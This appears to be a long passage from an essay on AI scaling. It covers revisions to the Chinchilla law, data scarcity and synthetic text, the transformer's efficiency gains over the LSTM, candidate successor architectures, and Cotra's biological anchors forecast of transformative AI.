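| Coefficients | GPT-3 | Infinite model, GPT-3's data | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Corrected (2024) | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.97 |
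| Smaller runs only (2026) | 2.04 | 1.98 | 2.02 |

With the corrected coefficients, Chinchilla no longer exactly ties the infinite model, but gets about 60% of the improvement that unlimited size would bring. With the 2026 refit it gets about 30%, though that refit has to be extrapolated almost 600-fold in compute to reach Chinchilla. Under all three fits, increasing model size on GPT-3's data lowers the loss by at most about 0.06, however large the model. By the corrected formula, a model trained on only 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla. That is 31 times Chinchilla's size, and training it would take nearly seven times the compute.

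A reduction of 0.06 sounds trivial, but the corrected formula puts the whole difference between Gopher and Chinchilla at about 0.03.

The form of the equation is also in some doubt. It adds the loss from a small model to the loss from limited data, as if neither affected the other. *Skaling* (2026) links the two, and on one set of training runs its equation's errors in predicting larger models were about a third as large as the additive law's. The 0.06 figure is rough because it extrapolates all the way to an infinite model.

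Chinchilla is strong evidence against the parameters-only reading of scaling. It does not count against the fixed-recipe reading, because Hoffmann and colleagues kept the transformer and the training objective and mainly changed the ratio of parameters to training data. By the corrected formula, a model with the right ratio reaches Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, so the discovery is a compute multiplier of about 2, in the middle of the range Amodei describes.

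### When the text runs out

If training data have to grow with model size, the supply of text becomes a limit. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with one trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion.

The best-known estimate of the supply of training text comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they updated in 2024. They multiplied the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the average amount of text on a page, and got roughly 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged that only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on after duplicates are removed, but that training on it repeatedly can be as useful as having several times as much text. Both adjustments together gave an effective stock of about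 300 trillion tokens. Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that continued, a single training run would use the whole stock some time between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

By this count, text has not run out yet. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, needs about 18 trillion tokens at 20 per parameter, or a sixteenth of the stock. Good text is scarcer, and Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that data are already the bottleneck, since developers now filter heavily and repeat the best material. They also argue that the shortage is worse in mathematics, code and less common languages. Demand for text is also growing faster than supply, because four times the compute calls for twice the text under the Chinchilla rule, and Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training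 under infinite compute*, cite annual growth of about 3% in web text and fourfold in pretraining compute.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that repetition helps, with diminishing returns, and that adding computer code roughly doubles the effective supply of text. In its formula, the first repeat is worth nearly as much as new text and each later one is worth less, so the total value levels off. The formula leaves out the harm that repetition can do in practice. A model that sees the same passages too often overfits, meaning that it starts to memorise them and its predictions on new text get worse.

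Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models of up to a billion parameters, for as many as 16 passes through the data, and added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form the penalty is proportional to:

number of repeats × parameters ÷ unique tokens

Larger models therefore overfit faster, but when data is short, the best choice under the fitted law is often still a larger model that makes fewer passes. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the optimum is 700 million parameters and ten passes under the original Chinchilla law, but 2.2 billion parameters and three passes under Lovelace and colleagues' law. They trained both, and the larger model had the lower perplexity, 17.7 against 20.4. So when text is scarce, extra parameters are a better use of compute than Chinchilla's 20-to-1 rule suggests.

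Kim and colleagues came close to testing an infinitely large model directly. They limited training data to 200 million tokens but set no limit on compute. With standard settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. They then raised weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times the usual level. With this change, loss fell steadily as models grew, towards a projected limit of 3.43 at infinite size. Averaging the predictions of three separately trained models of 300 million parameters each gave a loss below that limit. They then combined the two methods and extrapolated to infinitely many infinitely large models. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the resulting loss.

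The experiments are tiny compared with commercial training runs, and the best settings are still in dispute. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that earlier recommendations, including Lovelace and colleagues', are suboptimal because they kept the training settings fixed as models grew. But the experiments do show that a limit on data under one recipe need not hold under another, which favours the steady-invention reading over the fixed-recipe one.

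### Manufactured text

Developers can also have a language model write new training text. In the largest controlled study, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models on web text, machine-written versions of it, and mixtures. When a third of the text was rephrased web pages and the rest was ordinary web text, models reached the same loss five to ten times faster than on web text alone at large data budgets. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text, and training on machine-written textbooks alone was clearly worse. The benefit also looked smaller for larger models, so the method may help less at the frontier.

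In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) simulated a data shortage by giving models of up to 2 billion parameters only a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Another model reworded that text and put it into other formats, such as questions and answers. Yu and Xiong trained this rewriting model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for staying faithful to the source and for covering what the first models had not yet learned. Rewriting the text got 3.4 to 5.2 times as much value from it as repeating it did.

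Some of this gain may come from the rewriter's earlier training. Yu and Xiong's rewriter began as a finished language model, trained on far more text than the model that learned from its rewrites. Their faithfulness reward is meant to stop the rewriter from adding outside knowledge, but it may still pass on a better sense of how to explain things. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a model that improved by training on its own rephrasings, which is better evidence that more could be learned from the original text. It also found that a weak generator produced nothing useful.

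Unlike reinforcement learning, rephrasing fails the new-source test for a new paradigm, because the information still comes from the original pages. Villalobos and colleagues thought AI would probably have to learn from the real world at some point to go beyond what people already know.

### Total and active parameters

Since Chinchilla, parameter count has also come to mean two different numbers, total parameters and active parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large set of small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The total includes every parameter the model stores, while the active count includes only those it uses on any one token and determines the compute per token.

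The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes Trinity Large, an open model from the company Arcee AI with 400 billion total parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. It trained on 17 trillion tokens of web and synthetic text, which took 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using every parameter on every token would have taken 31 times as much compute. Trinity Large is more than twice the size of GPT-3 by total parameters, but less than a tenth of its size by active parameters. It had 43 training tokens per total parameter, or 1,300 per active parameter, so the 20-to-1 rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues derived for models that use all their parameters, doesn't directly apply to it.

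The design has drawbacks. The router has to spread the work evenly, and Trinity Large's early runs were unstable until the developers changed how its router did this. The chips that run the model also have to hold all 400 billion parameters in memory, even though most are idle at any moment.

### The cost of serving a model

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the Chinchilla rule minimises only the loss for a given training budget. The rule ignores the compute used to run the model. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as producing one, so running a model has used as much compute as training it once the model has produced three times as many tokens as it trained on. For Chinchilla that would be 4.2 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 125 billion tokens. At that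 rate Chinchilla would produce 4.2 trillion tokens in about five weeks.

Developers with many users therefore train smaller models than the rule recommends, on more text. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. This takes extra compute during training but saves more when people use the model. It also uses up the available text sooner. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the text would run out about a year earlier if leading models trained on five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter.

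Serving users also competes with training for chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5, released in summer 2025, took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, a larger model that had disappointed many people that February. A run that continued the earlier trend would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch's Josh You thought it would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while by another estimate answering users already took 44% of the company's compute. Companies had also found cheaper ways to improve models in post-training. GPT-5's smaller size is therefore weak evidence that making models larger had stopped improving them, because OpenAI had good reasons not to build a larger one in 2025 even if it would have been better.

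## The transformer and the LSTM: what a change of architecture was worth

The Chinchilla result changed how developers divided their compute, but not the network's architecture. Developers last replaced that soon after 2017, when the transformer displaced the LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from the 1990s. Hardly anyone disputes that this was a real change of architecture, so it is a good case for measuring how much compute a new idea is worth.

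### How each network reads

An LSTM reads a text one token at a time. It carries a memory of fixed size, and at each token, learned filters called gates set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. Each update depends on the previous memory, so the hardware has to process the text in order, even in training, when the whole text is available from the start. Everything the network will need later also has to fit into that one memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, give this limit as the reason such recurrent networks struggle to copy text or recall details.

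A transformer keeps a separate record for every token. Its attention layers compare each position with all earlier positions and draw directly on the relevant ones, whether five tokens back or 5,000. In training, the calculation for one position doesn't have to wait for the previous position's result, so a chip that does thousands of operations at once can process the whole passage together. However, doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons.

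### An estimate from past models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues made the best-known estimate of how much new methods have improved language models. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training data and perplexity on standard texts. They then fitted a scaling law like Chinchilla's, but let each parameter and each token count for more every year, by a constant percentage. On their preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better methods improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same years.

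Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution as a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This equals nearly two years of progress at the rate they estimated. But their formula assumed that a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so the estimated advantage could grow only slightly, from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵.

The overall rate is also uncertain. No comparison in the data shows a gain close to 22,000, and the method assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good techniques. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho accepts Parker Whitfill's objection that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. His best guess is still a tenfold gain each year, with a range of 2 to 50, but that includes post-training.

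### Small gains, and one that grows

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, reversed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Reversing a newer way of encoding each token's position raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and reversing a newer activation function raised it by a factor of 1.17. Changing the learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate figures for four improvements gives 3.55, but reversing all four together raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33.

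At this size, a modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs raised the total reduction to about 76 times, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the missing gains appear only at larger scales. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuned the learning rate for each family, and fitted power laws relating compute to the loss above a floor of 1.9. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with 2017-style parts, and 0.067 for the LSTM. Replacing the LSTM had changed the exponent far more than years of refinements to the transformer had. With these exponents, halving the loss above the floor takes about 1,700 times the compute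 for a modern transformer and about 31,000 times for an LSTM.

The two fitted curves cross near 10¹³ FLOP, where neither design has an advantage. Measured in multiples of that amount, a transformer needs the LSTM's compute raised to the power 0.067/0.093, or 0.72:

- **LSTM with 10¹⁶ FLOP:** the transformer needs 1,000^0.72 ≈ 145 multiples instead of 1,000, a sevenfold saving.
- **LSTM with 10²² FLOP:** the transformer needs (10⁹)^0.72 ≈ 3 million multiples instead of a billion, a 330-fold saving.

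An idea that simply halved the compute would save a factor of 2 in both cases.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the move from LSTMs to early transformers increased compute efficiency by a factor of 77 at 2017 compute levels and 352 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend for notable models in 2023. The Chinchilla rebalancing multiplies the 2023 gain by 3.7, and all other changes multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. This total is within a factor of seven of Ho and colleagues' figure, and most of it comes from the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing, whose benefits grow with scale.

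The total is fragile because it extrapolates from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude. Varying the gap between the exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning LSTMs at scale, and better settings might reduce the transformer's advantage. Other features of the study probably understate that advantage. The models processed only 128 tokens at a time, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers gain most over LSTMs on long contexts. Counting operations also ignores the time an LSTM loses by processing tokens one after another.

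The evidence that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows is stronger than the evidence for its exact size. On Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the transformer passes the slope and replacement tests for a new paradigm but fails the new-source test, because it learned from the same kind of text as the LSTM. The transformer is also strong evidence against the fixed-recipe reading of scaling. A developer who had kept enlarging LSTMs would still have seen the loss fall, but by 2023 would have needed hundreds of times as much compute to keep up with transformers.

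### Do ideas matter as much as scale?

How much the change from the LSTM to the transformer was worth depends on whether one measures it by the loss it removes or by the compute it saves. This table gives the loss above the floor, calculated from the fitted curves. The right-hand column is an extrapolation.

| | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Modern transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

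A million times more compute lowers the LSTM's loss by 2.03. Switching to a transformer lowers it by about 0.56 with either amount of compute. By this measure, scaling reduced loss three to four times as much as the change of architecture, which fits Ho and colleagues' estimate that 60% to 95% of the improvement in their data came from scaling.

The idea looks much bigger when measured in compute. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a factor of 352 equals roughly four years of growth. The two measures diverge because the loss curves flatten as compute increases. On the fitted curve, lowering the LSTM's loss by the same 0.56 with compute alone takes about 15 times as much compute at the low end and roughly 3,000 times as much at the high end. These factors are larger than the sevenfold and 330-fold savings above because they measure the extra compute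 the LSTM needs to match the transformer, and the LSTM's loss falls more slowly with compute.

Nothing since the transformer has had a comparable effect on efficiency, at least in public research. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, Patel and Han combined published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. Six years of better data raised efficiency by a factor of 12.0, while better model recipes raised it by a factor of only 3.7. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have raised efficiency by perhaps a factor of 10.

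Patel and Han warn against concluding that the work on models mattered little. Training tends to break down as networks grow, because the corrections to the parameters explode or vanish, or the chips run out of memory. Much research on models went into preventing this. It may save no compute in a small experiment, but without it developers could not use a large compute budget. The gains from better data might also shrink at scale, since a large model can absorb mediocre text that would waste a small one's capacity.

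Scale accounts for most of the measured fall in loss, but some of that scale was usable only because of ideas whose contribution a compute multiplier doesn't measure.

### Do ideas pay off only because of scale?

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress they studied may have been worth only a factor of 20 to an experimenter limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP. They also show how easily growth in compute can be mistaken for a series of inventions. If a developer trains mixture-of-experts transformers with ever more compute but invents nothing new, the models' efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

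A steady trend in effective compute is weak evidence that inventions arrive steadily, because much of the trend could come from one old invention whose value rises as budgets grow. This also matters for whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips.

Still, these efficiency gains do not depend entirely on scale. The transformer was already several times more efficient than the LSTM in experiments that took hours on eight older chips, and the twelvefold gain from data also appeared in small runs. Epoch AI adds that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent inventions do. The gains from scale also depended on the architecture, because more training compute would have improved LSTMs much less.

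Scale may also affect which ideas researchers find. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that an idea whose advantage grows with scale becomes harder to miss as budgets grow, since even a bad implementation of it beats a well-tuned older method. At small scale the same idea can look worthless. According to the fitted curves, a researcher with less than 10¹³ FLOP would have preferred the LSTM. Whether a proposed new paradigm wins or loses against transformers in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare at a billion times the compute.

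### Candidates to succeed the transformer

Most current candidates for a new architecture bring back some recurrence, because attention takes a lot of computation on long texts. The new recurrent layers use simpler updates than the LSTM did, which lets chips compute them in parallel during training.

One candidate is xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with standard transformers in 672 training runs, using models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. xLSTM had the lower loss at equal compute, over a compute range of almost five orders of magnitude. Its exponents were 0.046 to 0.047, against 0.047 to 0.050 for the transformers, so the slopes were nearly the same. (These exponents come from fits to the whole loss, with no floor term, and aren't comparable with Gundlach and colleagues'.) If a recurrent network can match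 the transformer's slope, the old LSTM's shallow slope probably came from its particular design rather than from recurrence.

Hybrids, which mix recurrent and attention layers, give a similar result. Merrill and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in which three of every four layers are recurrent, and compared it with a closely matched transformer, Olmo 3. The hybrid reached the same loss with 35% fewer tokens. In controlled runs on smaller models, the two designs had statistically indistinguishable scaling exponents, and the gain came from a lower coefficient on the data term. They project that the saving in tokens grows from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. But their uncertainty range for the loss at 10²² FLOP includes the possibility that the hybrid has no advantage.

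Hybrids may have advantages that don't show up in the loss. Merrill and colleagues gave small models short programs that change a set of values step by step, then had them report one of the values. Transformers lost track of the values as the number of steps grew, while purely recurrent models failed when they had to look up an entry in a long list. The hybrid handled both tasks, as well as problems that combined them. A change of architecture can therefore affect which tasks a network learns to do reliably, even if the scaling exponent stays the same.

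Some developers already build models that use full attention in only a minority of layers. The other layers are recurrent or attend only to a limited window of preceding tokens. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi-K3 as examples. So developers may be replacing the transformer a few layers at a time, which makes the replacement test hard to apply.

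Other candidates change the optimiser, the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter adjustments. AdamW has been the usual choice, and Muon is the main alternative. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports that Muon needs 1.55 times less compute than AdamW and a modified version of Muon 2.01 times less, with exponents near 0.05 for all three optimisers. Results at larger scale conflict. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fitted laws that predict Muon will do worse than AdamW once models reach 7 billion parameters, while *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a large-scale test in which Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the compute.

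The mixture-of-experts design is more likely to have changed the slope. Gundlach and colleagues treated its advantage as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought points to two studies in which its advantage over ordinary transformers grows with compute. The advantage is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at only 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, so its size is still very uncertain.

The most direct evidence of a changed exponent comes from Chen and colleagues' method of adding layers during training. They tested their fitted law with a run using eight times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, and the loss was slightly lower than predicted. However, they only projected the standard transformer's loss at that scale from smaller runs. One of their modified designs lost its better exponent when they reused settings tuned for a standard transformer, so earlier studies that found no change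 in exponent may have missed one through poor tuning. They project a 2.7-fold compute saving at 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas moving from LSTMs to transformers saved a factor of hundreds at a thousandth of that compute.

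## The biological anchors forecast: deriving a date from the compute of brains and evolution

Scaling laws relate compute to loss, but they give no date for transformative AI (TAI). The best-known attempt to calculate one is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra took the human brain as proof that some finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a comparable model, then worked out when a developer could afford that much.

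Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra asked when a project could obtain enough compute to train a single "transformative model", whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. This is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive. By "transformative", she meant raising economic growth tenfold, from about 3% a year to about 30%. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with the network designs and algorithms of 2020, if researchers had two to five years to work out the details. When she announced the report in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

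### From a brain to a training run

The calculation starts from an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal crosses each one roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If reproducing a synapse's response to one signal takes between 1 and 100 operations, the brain performs very roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and Cotra used that figure as her central estimate.

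Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. The factor of ten is a judgment. Machines tend to use between 10 and 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, which suggests that artificial networks may also be less efficient than brains. But a transformative model wouldn't need every ability that evolution gave people. Cotra also compared existing models with animals of similar computing power. She thought it reasonable to call AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, about as sophisticated as a bee.

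Cotra then converted computing power into a parameter count. In most networks, each parameter takes part in 1 to 100 operations every time the network runs, and she expected a model working at human speed to run 0.1 to 10 times a second. These ranges imply between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central figure was 3 × 10¹⁴, more than a thousand times GPT-3's 175 billion.

Cotra's central assumption for turning parameters into training data was:

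data points = 1,700 × parameters^0.8

The exponent was a compromise. Many theoretical results imply 1, meaning that data should grow in proportion to parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments on language models implied 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and Hestness and colleagues' earlier ones implied 1.39. Cotra gave more weight to Kaplan and colleagues because their method was closer to what she wanted to predict. (Two years later, the Chinchilla result suggested about 1.) With 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, roughly two for each parameter.

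### Horizon length

How much compute a data point takes depends on how long the model has to run before it gets useful feedback. A model that predicts text gets feedback at every token. A model that is learning to manage a research project might have to work for months before anyone could tell whether a change to its parameters had helped. Cotra called this period the effective horizon length, and the full formula is:

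training compute = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per data point × data points

Lengthening the horizon from one second to one year multiplies the required training compute by about 30 million. Cotra described the horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

Cotra's argument for a long horizon begins with how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and AlphaStar trained on 400,000 years' worth of StarCraft. A model that automated much of the economy, or the hardest parts of science, would constantly face problems its training had not covered, so Cotra thought it would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She doubted researchers could design such an efficient learning algorithm by hand and expected them to rely on meta-learning,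 in which ordinary, slow training produces a network with its own, faster way of learning. Evolution probably did something similar when it produced animals that learn well, and it took a generation, often months or years, to test each variation. Training a good learner might need a horizon of similar length.

Nobody had trained such a learner by 2020. Cotra's framework offers one explanation, that the models were too small and their horizons too short, though someone who wants a new paradigm could instead take the absence as a sign that the method was wrong. To illustrate her explanation, Cotra estimated the cost of a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour, 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which would put the model between a bee and a mouse in size. The formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million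 at an optimistic 2020 price. No one had much reason to spend that on a model that learns video games, so its absence was weak evidence against scaling.

Cotra also saw several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a model for steps they expect to help later, much as adults praise children for doing homework. Developers could train a model on short pieces of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a difficult decision, and then train the model to reach the same decision directly. Reasoning models, which appeared four years later, also build long solutions from short steps. Some skills carry over from short tasks to long ones, as the rules of addition do from small numbers to large ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota beat strong human players in games of about 20 minutes after training with a horizon of about 2 minutes, mostly because it was so good at fast combat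 that it could win with mediocre strategy.

Any realistic training run would mix short and long tasks, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's simple models, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to tasks of the next length, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 4.4 years if that share is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%.

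### The six anchors

Cotra split the range of horizons into short, medium and long, and treated each as a separate hypothesis about the compute required. She added three more, one each for a human lifetime, the genome and evolution. Each weight in the table is her probability that the hypothesis roughly describes the minimum compute needed with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
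|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-scale network; data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A brain-scale computation with 750 million parameters; data points of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-scale network; data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
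| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-scale network; data points of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the evolution anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

Even the short-horizon estimate is about 30 million times the compute that went into GPT-3. Cotra treated the long-horizon network as a cautious default because it doesn't depend on researchers finding a shortcut for teaching long-term skills. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she thought some combination of shortcuts would probably reduce the horizon from months or years to hours or days.

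The lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds, about 32 years, to get 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times GPT-3's training compute. Cotra raised this estimate a thousandfold, partly because models need far more experience than people do, and partly because babies may be born with a grasp of things such as faces and physical objects. She still found the result implausibly low. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, and if a little more than that were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one already. She therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its central estimate to 10²⁸ FLOP. It also removed about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's probability, but hardly affected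 the other anchors.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that developers would have to do as much computation as natural selection did. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago. She reasoned that the typical ancestor was tiny for most of that time, so she assumed an average population of 10²¹ animals, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm, 10⁴ FLOP per second. Together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP every second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP in total.

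The genome anchor assumes as much computing power as the neural network anchors, but only as many parameters as there are bytes of information in the human genome, about 750 million. Evolution searched through genomes, which are compact instructions for growing brains, and researchers might be able to do the same. Cotra doubted that they could do it soon, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations instead of the usual 1 to 100, and because researchers would already be using such compact designs to save compute if they worked well. She found it more plausible that the genome's size indicates how much an ordinary network would have to learn over long horizons.

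She also had doubts because the mouse genome is about the same size as ours. If the genome determined how much training a model needed, one that learned video games as fast as a person would cost only a few million dollars, but researchers had tried and failed to build such models.

### When no amount of compute is enough

Cotra thought there was about a 10% chance that a transformative model would need more compute than even the evolution anchor predicts. She could see how someone might defend 25%, but not 50% or more. In the forecast, she assumed that in this case there would be no transformative AI before 2100.

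The requirement could be that high for two reasons. Cotra's numbers might be far too low, for example because a transformative model has to be much larger than a brain. Or current training methods might be fundamentally limited, so that they get stuck on poor solutions and never find a transformative model, even in a network large enough to contain one. The second possibility is closest to what people mean when they say AI needs a new paradigm. Cotra saw no strong reason to expect it, since simple training methods had already produced many useful skills, including the use of language.

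She also argued that evolution should be fairly easy to improve on. Neural networks had learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution took to produce those abilities. Natural selection was also inefficient, because population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could support, and survival was a noisy test of intelligence. Developers could use smaller populations and clearer tests. These arguments give good reason to think that a working method would need less than 10⁴¹ FLOP, but they are weaker evidence that the methods of 2020 would work at all. Cotra acknowledged that the weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person.

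### From a compute requirement to a date

The second half of the model estimates how much compute developers could afford each year and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount required. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every two and a half years before levelling off.

She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a maximum of 1% of the largest economy's annual output. She based this cap on projects such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later judged her assumptions about hardware prices and spending pretty close to what happened.

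For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied on an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a landmark 2012 model halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed slower progress towards a transformative model, with the requirement halving every 2 to 3.5 years, because researchers can't measure progress towards such a model as directly as progress on an image-recognition benchmark. She also capped the total improvement, with caps ranging from a factor of 100 for the two anchors that require the least compute to a factor of 100,000 for the evolution anchor.

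The medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, shows how the steps fit together:

- **Brain:** 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.
- **Model:** 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second.
- **Parameters:** 3 × 10¹⁴.
- **Training data:** 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points.
- **Horizon:** 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 subjective seconds per data point.

Multiplying the computing power, the horizon and the number of data points gives about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra's central estimate is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of that, probably because she combined whole probability distributions rather than just their central values. For this anchor, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two years, up to a total reduction of 1,000-fold.

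The table projects her 3 × 10³⁴ forward in time, with the largest economy's output starting at $21 trillion in 2020 and growing by 3% a year. Each trend continues at its full rate until it reaches its limit.

| Year | Largest training budget | FLOP per dollar | Affordable compute | Required compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³² |
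| 2040 | $181 billion | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 10²⁰ | 4 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

In 2025, the required compute is about 13 million times what anyone can afford. Affordable compute overtakes the requirement in about 2044, or somewhat later in Cotra's model, where the trends slow gradually as they approach their limits.

Because the requirement is uncertain, the crossing is only the year in which this anchor gives an even chance that a developer can afford enough compute. To get an overall probability for a given year, Cotra multiplied each anchor's weight by the chance that its requirement was below the affordable compute, then added up the results. When affordable compute reaches the medium-horizon anchor's central estimate, that anchor contributes half of its 30% weight, or 15 percentage points. By then, the short-horizon anchor has contributed most of its 20%,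 and the evolution anchor almost nothing.

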